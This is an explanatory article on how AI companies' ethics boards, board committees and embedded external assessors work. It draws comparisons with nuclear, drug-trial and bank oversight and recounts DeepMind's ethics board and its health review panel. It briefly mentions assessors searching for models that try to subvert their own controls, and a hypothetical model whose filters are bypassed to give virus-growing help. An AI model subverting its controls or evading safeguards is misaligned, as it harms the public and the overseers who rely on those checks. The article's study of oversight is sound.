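# Ethics boards, advisory councils and external oversight bodies at AI companies

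## Kinds of oversight body and the powers they can hold

Since about 2014, AI companies have set up bodies to check their own conduct. Some are panels of professors who meet a few times a year to give advice. Others are committees of the company's own directors with the right to delay a product, or teams from outside organisations who work on site at the company and publish what they find. The bodies' names (ethics board, advisory council, safety committee, auditor) are a poor guide to what they can do. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

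### How a company is governed

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The directors are legally responsible for the company, and they appoint and can dismiss its chief executive. The chief executive and the other executives run the business from day to day, and nearly everyone else works for them. The details vary by jurisdiction, and Delaware's rules matter most here because OpenAI and Anthropic, like many American companies, are incorporated there.

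Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. Shareholders can't give the executives orders, but the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove any director, with or without a reason. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for lay readers, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's decisions. It also describes directors' two fiduciary duties, care (roughly, informing themselves before they decide) and loyalty (putting the company's interests ahead of their own). Loyalty includes a duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up and heed a system for reporting serious risks. If directors decide carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, a court will generally not second-guess them, even when the decision turns out badly.

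A board can hand a subject such as audit or safety to a board committee, which only directors can sit on. The committee can use nearly all of the board's powers, but it can't change the company's bylaws or approve most matters that legally require a shareholder vote. A professor who joins a company's "ethics board" gains none of the directors' power and would normally have to become a director to get it.

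An outsider can also advise the board. Directors have legal protection when they rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert, but they don't have to follow the advice. A company can also promise, in a contract with an outside body, to carry out that body's decisions. Or the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, can give the holders of a special class of shares the right to elect some of the directors. Anthropic used special shares to give a trust a say in who sits on its board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the safety policies of 12 developers, found that only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside the board of directors.

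OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of such a company need not maximise shareholder value even when they approve a change of control, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) explains.

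This lets the directors of a public benefit corporation hold back a lucrative model for safety's sake, but very little in the statute would make them do so. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, free of conflicts and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less). A member of the public harmed by the company's product has no claim on this ground.

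### Five kinds of body

An advisory council is a group of outsiders whom a company asks for advice that it is free to ignore. An ethics board is a standing body that judges whether a company's products or research are acceptable. Despite the name it is usually advisory too, and it is not the board of directors. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of 2019 had eight members and planned four meetings a year. Google closed it one week after announcing it, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, recount. (They use "ethics board" more loosely, for any collective body meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, so their examples include staff committees and Meta's content tribunal.)

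A review council consists of a company's own staff or executives, who decide or advise on whether a project or model goes ahead. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversaw the company's human rights policy and played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Staff members know how the company works and can get information informally from colleagues. But their careers depend on the executives whose plans they may have to criticise, and senior management can disband the council at any time.

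OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee, and its history shows why a body's powers shouldn't be judged by its name. When OpenAI (2024) formed it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. By September it had four members, none of them an OpenAI executive, and was chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave it authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Fortune (2025) describes the committee simply as a panel that can halt releases. OpenAI's wording doesn't settle whether the four members could stop a model against the wishes of the other directors. The company's safety policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*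 quotes, assigns the power to reverse a decision to "the Board".

An external adjudicator rules on cases, and the company promises in advance to accept the rulings. Meta's Oversight Board does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that hires the board's members. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions were binding. Even this binding force is fairly modest, because the members can't restore a post themselves, and a company that defied this kind of adjudicator would at worst be legally liable for breach of contract.

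An outside assessor is a separate organisation that examines an AI company's models or safeguards. An embedded assessor does so with access close to an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, began working this way at Anthropic in October 2026 (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The assessors investigate and report, but the company decides whether to release a model.

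Much of this work now depends on the safety framework, a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each requires. A framework might, for instance, forbid the release of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until certain protections work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that in most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion in deciding whether such protections work. It credited only three of the 12 developers with board-level oversight of risk. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90% on this measure. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee.

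### Six questions to ask of any such body

The kind of body indicates its strength only roughly. The following questions give a better idea, and most of them draw on the design choices that Schuett and colleagues set out.

1. Who appoints and removes the members? A company that picks every new member can change a body's direction over time without ever overruling it. Schuett and colleagues think a body is more independent if it chooses its own later members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision.

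2. Who pays? Axon, which makes Tasers, paid the members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Meta funded its trust several years ahead, which makes it harder to use next year's money as a threat. Payment is only one of several tests of independence.

3. What can it see? Outsiders depend on public information and on whatever the company chooses to share. The company can leave things out, send them late or bury the important page in a very long document, and it may do some of this without meaning to.

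4. Do its decisions bind? Binding power is a right to decide something the company must then carry out, such as delaying a release. Members without it can still apply pressure by going public or resigning, and employees or shareholders may take up the cause.

5. Can it publish? Here the small print matters a lot. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that they rested on redacted material. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

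6. Who can abolish it? Usually the company can. The critic Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, presses this point against embedded assessors: whatever authority METR has over Anthropic, Anthropic can revoke.

### One risky release under three arrangements

Larkspur, an invented company, plans to release a new model on 1 June. In May its testers try 50 times to get around the model's filters. Four attempts succeed, and in each of those four the model gives usable help with growing a dangerous virus. Larkspur's safety framework requires "robust" safeguards for a model with this ability. The engineers want six weeks to repair the filters. The chief executive thinks filters that fail four times in 50 are robust enough, and a rival is about to launch.

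Suppose first that Larkspur has only an advisory council of eight outsiders. Its next regular meeting is in July, so unless somebody at the company calls a special one, the members will learn about the problem from the news, if at all. Suppose somebody does call one. The members see a short summary, and six of the eight recommend waiting. The chief executive releases the model on 1 June anyway. Two members resign and explain why if their confidentiality agreements allow it. After the release, that might embarrass Larkspur into speeding up the repair.

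Larkspur could instead have a committee of four directors with authority to delay a release. If they read the test results and vote three to one to wait, the executives have to obey, and the model comes out in mid-July with better filters. The chief executive can still appeal to the full board, which may be able to take back the power it delegated, and angry shareholders can replace the directors, but both take time and leave a record.

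Under Delaware's default rule, a committee acts by a majority of the members present, so a two-to-two vote neither approves a release nor delays it. The model would then be held back if Larkspur's rules require the committee's approval before any release, but would go out on schedule if they only allow the committee to order a delay. The right to delay is also of little use if directors don't know about a problem. All four might have voted for release if management had described the tests as "92% successful" and left out the virus.

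In the third version, Larkspur has no such committee, but an outside assessor has staff in the building. They run their own tests instead of relying on a summary, and find another way around the filters that Larkspur's people had missed. They tell the company, which releases the model on 1 June anyway. Three weeks later the assessor publishes its report, leaving out the method for getting around the filters so that nobody can copy it. Customers ask questions, a regulator writes a letter, and Larkspur finishes the repair in July, after the public has had the flawed version for about six weeks. In a happier variant, the chief executive knows in May what the report will conclude and postpones the launch to avoid the embarrassment. This depends on the assessor being free to publish the damaging part, and on the chief executive caring what people think of it.

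### Why a company might want one

The most obvious reason to set up an ethics board is expertise. Many directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to supervise, and few boards of directors have members who can judge a virology test for themselves. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board can give directors another source of advice.

A company may also want outsiders to believe what it tells them. Anthropic says it invites assessors in because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, since some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An assessor can look at the private evidence and publish a reasoned conclusion about it.

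Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and they can threaten to leave if they think their employer has betrayed its principles. A trusted oversight body gives them somewhere to raise concerns before they go to the press, and it may reassure people who are deciding whether to join.

Finally, a company with a respectable oversight body of its own can argue that the government needn't impose one. Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses such a body to look responsible or put off regulation without changing its conduct. A company may have several of these motives, and its executives may disagree about which matters most. Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to resist a body with legally binding powers, mainly because it would take power away from them.

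## Safety oversight in nuclear plants, drug trials and banks before AI

Nuclear operators, drug makers and banks had to let other people check their work long before AI companies set up ethics boards. In all three industries, the company stays responsible for safety, a committee or outside body reviews its work, and a government agency can step in if the review fails.

### Nuclear plants and the industry's own inspectors

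The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, keeps resident inspectors at the plants and can order a plant to shut down. The technical rules attached to a plant's licence have traditionally also required two review committees. In one, the plant's managers review safety procedures, proposed changes and violations. The other is above the plant in the company hierarchy. Under an industry standard that the NRC endorsed in the 1970s, it must have at least five members, with only a minority from the plant's operating staff, and meet at least twice a year. Both committees advise executives but cannot shut down the reactor. Many utilities have since moved the committee requirements from the licence into their quality assurance programmes, which the NRC also oversees.

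In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and that the industry should police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, and members' dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million. Its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives from the companies it inspects. This is a clear conflict of interest, but the members also have a strong reason to want strict inspections, because an accident at one plant would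 hurt all of them.

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. For the fullest evaluations, it has historically sent 18 to 25 experts, some borrowed from other utilities. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, and they examine maintenance, engineering, fire protection and managers' behavior. INPO gives each plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the result in person.

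INPO can't fine anybody or close a plant. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes its method as peer pressure. Chief executives must attend a meeting about the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), so they can't leave a bad result to a subordinate. The chairman of American Electric Power told the same publication that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units but was less sure about two of his coal units.

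A plant's results also affect what its owner pays for insurance, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities set up for themselves. This insurer underwrites essentially all the property cover of American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), so a utility with poor results can't easily switch to another insurer. If a member still won't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the member's chief executive and then with its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

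The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations blamed the senior management of the company that ran the plant and took its criticism to the board. The company's president and chairman both left in 1988.

INPO has also had success with more routine problems. Failures of main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO started sending specialist teams to plants in 2004 and stopped when performance improved. At the end of 2024 the typical American plant could produce more than 93% of its maximum output, close to a record. This is INPO's own account, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

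INPO keeps plant ratings confidential. It argues that staff would stop talking frankly to inspectors if their answers might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. GAO found in 1991 that the NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not take copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. Private oversight can also displace public oversight, even when both sides mean well. Over two years, the NRC dropped about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982, it had also cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing something similar.

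### How the overseers missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, like other reactors of its type, uses cooling water that contains boric acid. If the water leaks, the acid can eat through ordinary steel, in some tests at about four inches a year. On 5 March 2002 workers had just repaired a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place, but the acid had eaten all the way through, leaving a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, still held in the reactor's high-pressure water. Congress's auditors, the GAO, called the incident the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

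The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes what each of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant's many overseers did. The company's Nuclear Review Board observed in 2001 that a leak was fouling the plant's air coolers, which the staff already knew. The quality auditors praised engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning acid deposits off the reactor lid during the refuelling shutdown of 2000, but the engineers had left deposits near the centre, where little was visible on camera. The auditors had relied on a written report and hadn't looked at the lid, or at the videotapes in which the people inspecting it marvelled at "mountains" of boron.

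At a public meeting in August, managers from the plant's owner said the review board typically didn't meet at the plant during refuelling shutdowns because everybody was too busy (NRC, 2002). But shutdowns are when people can get at the lid. The managers also recalled asking an internal group of safety engineers whether the plant could delay cutting larger inspection openings in the structure around the lid. The engineers seemed uneasy and asked if the work could be done sooner, but then agreed to the delay. The company put off the work at least 11 times and disbanded the group in 2000.

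The regulator, the NRC, also failed to act promptly. Its senior resident inspector learned of the deposits in spring 2000 but neither followed up nor told his supervisor. In late 2001 the NRC prepared an order to shut the plant by 31 December so that workers could check for cracks. After the owner sent more information, the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

Quality staff warned in about 1999 that the company was bad at finding the causes of its problems and that the same ones kept coming back. Senior managers admitted doing little about it. The engineering department shrank from 218 people in 1991 to 123 in 2001. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. The clues were spread among people who each saw only a few, and several of the checkers depended on paperwork from the staff they were checking. Afterwards, outside organisations carried out 20 independent assessments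 of the plant, and the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner had fixed its organisational problems.

### Drug trials and the people who see the results first

A company testing its own drug would like the drug to work. The patients in the trial, on the other hand, need somebody to notice quickly if it is killing them. A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who regularly review a trial's data and recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop it, as Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains. (The sponsor is the company or institute responsible for the trial.)

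Independent oversight of clinical trials goes back to the 1960s. In 1967 a committee led by Bernard Greenberg, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, advised the US National Heart Institute on how to run large trials across many hospitals. The Greenberg report recommended that senior experts with no part in a trial oversee it, and that there be a way to stop it early.

In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. Typically a statistician outside the sponsor's trial team has the list of who is getting which, and prepares two reports. The open report gives totals, such as how many patients have joined and how many have died. The closed report, which the sponsor doesn't see, splits the deaths by treatment. *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors*, a 2001 draft from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers the risks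 of showing sponsors these comparisons early. A sponsor who knew that the drug was doing worse than the placebo might change what the trial measures, and doctors who heard a rumour might stop enrolling patients.

Checking a drug trial's results early gives a committee more chances to mistake luck for a real effect. Researchers often summarise the difference between two groups as a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error (roughly, how much it would typically vary by chance). If a drug does nothing, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. But a committee that checks five times, and stops as soon as z passes either limit, will wrongly declare an effect about 14% of the time.

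Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a popular solution in 1979. It requires very strong evidence at first and less as results come in. With five evenly spaced looks, the threshold at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5%.

| Look | Share of results in | z needed to stop | Chance of a z this extreme at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
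| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo. At the second look, with results for 400 patients in each group, 60 have died on the placebo and 40 on the drug. The z of about 2.1 would pass the ordinary test but is well short of the 3.23 needed to stop, so the trial goes on. At the third look, with results for 600 patients in each group, 90 have died on the placebo and 57 on the drug. z is now about 2.9, above the threshold of 2.63, so the committee can recommend stopping so that everybody can have the drug. Members may still use their judgment, for instance if the drug has a nasty side effect, and committees often act on weaker evidence when a drug seems harmful.

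In 1989 monitors of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two drugs, encainide and flecainide, were harming patients. Doctors were widely giving them to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, believing that they prevented sudden death. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo. The monitors recommended stopping this part of the trial, years before its planned end.

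On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a large, mostly American trial. The trial's monitors had seen more recent and less favourable results. They wrote to the company and to government health officials, and shortly after midnight the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made their concern public. Two days later AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis, which put the figure at 76%. The difference was small, but the dispute was embarrassing because people already had doubts about the vaccine. The monitors couldn't stop the company from issuing a misleading press release, but they were able to get it corrected within days because they had the data and officials who would listen.

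Data monitoring committees have little legal backing. FDA rules require one only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent. In other trials, the sponsor can choose whether to use one and can in principle reject its advice. But a company that ignored a recommendation to stop the trial would later need FDA approval for the drug.

### Banks and the examiners who work inside them

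Federal Reserve rules require a large American bank's parent company to have a risk committee on its board of directors. An independent director must chair it, at least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex firm, and the committee must meet at least quarterly. The company also needs a chief risk officer, who reports both to this committee and to the chief executive, and can therefore tell directors about problems that other executives want to hide.

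At the biggest banks, government examiners also work on site year-round. Federal law lets national bank examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their reports are confidential, but regulators can turn the findings into binding orders. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance and risk management. Wells Fargo replaced several directors and spent years fixing these problems, and the Federal Reserve lifted the restriction in June 2025.

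Silicon Valley Bank also had the required structures, at least on paper. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. It failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. That April, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review that first blamed the bank's managers and its directors, who had not held the managers to account. The bank had gone without a chief risk officer for much of 2022. When its own models showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

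Barr criticized his own institution almost as harshly. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses, but they spent too long collecting evidence and didn't force the bank to act.

Working inside a bank can make examiners even slower to confront it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and described a culture of deference in which people looked for consensus, feared contradicting their superiors and sometimes came to share the banks' views. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed until it dismissed her in 2012, later released secret recordings of colleagues who seemed reluctant to press the bank. The New York Fed rejected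 her allegations. This evidence comes from interviews and one disputed case, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### Where the strength came from, and what AI lacks

Most of these bodies have little power of their own. Nuclear review committees and drug trial monitors only advise, and INPO's most severe penalty is suspension. Companies follow their advice largely because government agencies have power over them. A utility can lose its licence, a drug company can't sell a drug without approval, and a bank has to obey its regulator's orders. An American AI company needs no federal licence to release a model, and the White House accord under which six companies promised to hire auditors is voluntary. The European Union is closer to the older industries, since its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and to fine the developer.

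AI also has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer, which uses a plant's private rating to set its premium. In 1979, utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could tell each other about their failures without losing customers. AI companies compete with each other, and a rival could benefit from an honest account of what went wrong.

Drug trial monitors also have the advantage of a numerical threshold set before the results come in. AI companies' safety frameworks try to do something similar, but most leave the chief executive to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Deaths are also much easier to count than the ways someone might misuse a model. An AI company could still promise to delay a release if a test gives a certain result, and let outsiders run the test.

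Access may be the easiest of these conditions to copy. Anthropic has likened its embedded METR assessors to resident bank examiners, and people who can see the raw evidence are less likely to repeat the mistake of the Davis-Besse auditors. But METR, unlike bank examiners, has no legal right to be there. Examiners can become deferential even with that right, and assessors whom the company can remove have even more reason to defer.

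## DeepMind's ethics board and health review panel, 2014–2021

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer program that could do any intellectual task a human can. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they made an ethics board a condition of the sale, to try to make oversight harder for an owner to remove. The board was meant to oversee AGI if DeepMind ever built it. In 2016 DeepMind also set up a panel of outsiders to review its work with British hospitals. The panel published its findings, its spending and its worries about Google, but most of what is known about the ethics board comes from anonymous sources.

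### A condition of the sale

By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but wouldn't agree to these conditions, so they sold to Google in January 2014. Reports of the price range from just over $500 million to $650 million.

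The public learned of the ethics board from a leak. Two people familiar with the deal told The Information, a technology news site, that Google had agreed to set one up, and TheDomains (2014) quoted the article at length. Hassabis later discussed the board on the record, confirming that it existed. According to 9to5Google, he said that people at Google needed to be aware of the possible dangers, but added, "We're still playing Atari games currently."

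The ethics board's powers are much less certain. In *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 article in the magazine *1843*, Hal Hodson reported that the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, before Google bought DeepMind. The contract reportedly gave an "Ethics Board" control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. Another source told him that all three founders had seats. If this is right, the board had binding power over what could be DeepMind's most valuable asset. But the account of the contract comes from one anonymous person, and Hodson did not publish the text. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from the start.

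Even a well-drafted contract of this kind would have weaknesses. People disagree about what counts as AGI, so someone has to decide when the board's power begins, and outsiders don't know who. Enforcing the contract also requires a party willing to sue. Google owned DeepMind after the sale, and a sole shareholder can normally replace the directors who would have to approve a lawsuit. The lawyers may have addressed this, for instance by giving the founders their own rights.

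Hodson also described a less formal protection. Many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have them working in London than at Facebook. This gave Hassabis considerable bargaining power as long as the researchers stayed loyal to him.

### One meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room at SpaceX, just outside Elon Musk's office, three people familiar with the meeting told Metz and colleagues. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale, partly to keep an eye on it. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page, its chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman also attended. Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the whole thing was "basically bullshit".

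Four months later Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, and Hoffman was one of its early backers. DeepMind presumably did not want to brief a board with members who were funding a competitor. No later meeting has a reported date. It is unclear how this board relates to the contractual board that Hodson described. They may have been the same body, or Google and DeepMind may have abandoned one and kept the other only formally.

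DeepMind would not name the members of its ethics board. The Guardian asked about the board several times over three years and got one answer on the record. In 2016 a reporter asked Suleyman what gave Google the right to choose the members without any oversight. Suleyman replied that he had asked Page exactly that question, according to Nature World News (2016).

Without the members' names, nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether its ethics board was independent of Google or of DeepMind itself. Some secrecy can be useful, as with the nuclear industry's confidential plant ratings, but the nuclear inspectors do not hide who sits on their board.

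Suleyman said the board dealt with the ethics of AGI, which he expected to be 10 to 30 years away, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* (October 2017). The board therefore had little to do with anything DeepMind was selling or testing at the time, including an app that had already caused legal trouble for one of its partner hospitals.

### The research unit and the talks on independence

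That month DeepMind launched a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society to study the effects of AI on the world. It had eight full-time researchers and six outside fellows, and planned to grow to 25 staff within a year. They would study subjects such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, and publish all their work. Quartz found no indication that they would examine DeepMind's own conduct, although the unit's name made it sound like an oversight body.

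The founders were meanwhile negotiating with Google for more independence. Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed after years. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), the options DeepMind's leaders proposed included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Suleyman has since confirmed the attempt in his 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, where he describes a plan for a "global interest company" with independent trustees alongside its ordinary directors.

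The founders argued that no single corporation should control a technology as powerful as AGI. Google's reasons for resisting are easy to guess from DeepMind's accounts. The laboratory lost £282 million in 2017, and the £54 million it billed to other companies in the group was little more than a quarter of what it spent on staff. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was covering the losses and had little reason to give up control of a laboratory it was funding. By 2017 the founders could no longer threaten to sell to another buyer, as they could in 2013, because they had already sold the company.

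Google ended the talks in April 2021. From then on, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind also had its own internal review councils. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to keep up with competitors (Alba and Love, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, 2023). Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026 and then became its chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). It isn't publicly clear whether the agreement that Hodson described outlasted any of these changes.

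### 1.6 million hospital records

In July 2015 DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), after doctors there asked it for help with acute kidney injury. This sudden kidney damage affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital and has few early symptoms. The main warning is a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, but a busy doctor may not see the test result for hours.

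DeepMind built an app called Streams that sent alerts to doctors' and nurses' phones. The app displayed warnings from a standard NHS formula and, as the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) explained, contained no AI.

In October and November 2015 DeepMind received identifiable records of 1.6 million Royal Free patients, covering five years, to test the app. The records could show whether a patient had HIV, had taken an overdose or had had an abortion. Hardly any of the patients knew about the transfer. Its scale came out in April 2016, when Hodson, then at New Scientist, obtained the data-sharing agreement. In November 2016 DeepMind and the Royal Free replaced the agreement with a clearer one.

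Julia Powles, a legal scholar then at Cambridge, and Hodson published a longer critique in *Health and Technology* in March 2017, which mainly disputed the hospital's legal argument. An NHS hospital can normally share a patient's records with the people treating that patient, because it can assume the patient agrees. The Royal Free said that Streams counted as "direct care" of this kind. Powles and Hodson answered that most of the 1.6 million people would never have a kidney injury, so DeepMind could not be helping to treat them. They also doubted that DeepMind was only following the hospital's instructions.

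DeepMind replied that the paper contained serious errors and treated an ordinary kind of NHS contract as unprecedented. The hospital had a practical reason to share patients' histories, because the formula compares a new creatinine result with the patient's earlier ones, and nobody can know in advance who will arrive with failing kidneys. This is a reasonable argument for sharing five years of blood tests, but a much weaker one for sharing records of abortions.

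On 3 July 2017 Elizabeth Denham, Britain's Information Commissioner, found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. Patients would not reasonably have expected the hospital to use their records to test the Streams app, and the hospital had not told them enough about it. Denham didn't fine the Royal Free or make it stop using the app. The hospital promised to establish a proper legal basis for the work, assess the privacy risks and pay for an outside audit.

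Denham found against the hospital because she regarded it as the "data controller", the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, and DeepMind as a "data processor", which handles data on the controller's instructions. DeepMind still admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and had thought too much about doctors and too little about patients.

### Why the patients' lawsuit failed

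Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records had gone to DeepMind, claiming misuse of private information. English law lets one person sue for a group like this only if all its members have the same interest in the claim. Prismall therefore couldn't rely on embarrassing details in any one patient's file, because they didn't apply to the other patients, so he asked for the same basic compensation for everyone.

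The drawback of this approach is that the court has to judge the claim as if it came from the person in the group with the weakest case. That could be somebody who visited the hospital once about a sprained ankle and then told all their friends. In May 2023 the High Court held that such a patient would have no realistic prospect of winning, and it threw out the claim without a trial. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. Somebody whose file recorded an overdose might have had a much better case alone, but few people would pay for a lawsuit against Google over one hospital record. The courts never decided whether the transfer had violated the privacy of patients with more sensitive records.

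### A panel with a budget and no gag

DeepMind announced its Independent Review Panel in February 2016, along with its new health division, DeepMind Health. According to the Science Media Centre, the panel's members were invited that June. DeepMind had received the records before both dates, so the panel could not have warned against sending them.

Suleyman chose all nine members. The others elected Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, as chair. Richard Horton edited the medical journal *The Lancet*, Donal O'Donoghue was a kidney specialist, and Mike Bracken had run the British government's digital service. Martin Bromiley was an airline pilot who campaigned for safer hospitals. Eileen Burbidge invested in technology start-ups. Elisabeth Buggins, Matthew Taylor and John Tooke had all led health or public policy organisations.

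Suleyman wrote in the 2017 report that the company needed people who would "yell at us", and that he had known none of the panel's members before. The panel, however, recalled that none of its members had worked with him and that "many" had not met him, which suggests that some had.

DeepMind gave the health review panel unusually generous terms. The panel received £50,000 a year to pay for a secretariat and could hire experts with the money without asking permission. When it spent £59,315 in its first year, DeepMind covered the difference. Members signed no confidentiality agreement and could talk to the press freely. Suleyman said that DeepMind's lawyers had taken some convincing. The panel's only obligation was to publish a report every year. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, thought that other companies with sensitive data should copy the arrangement.

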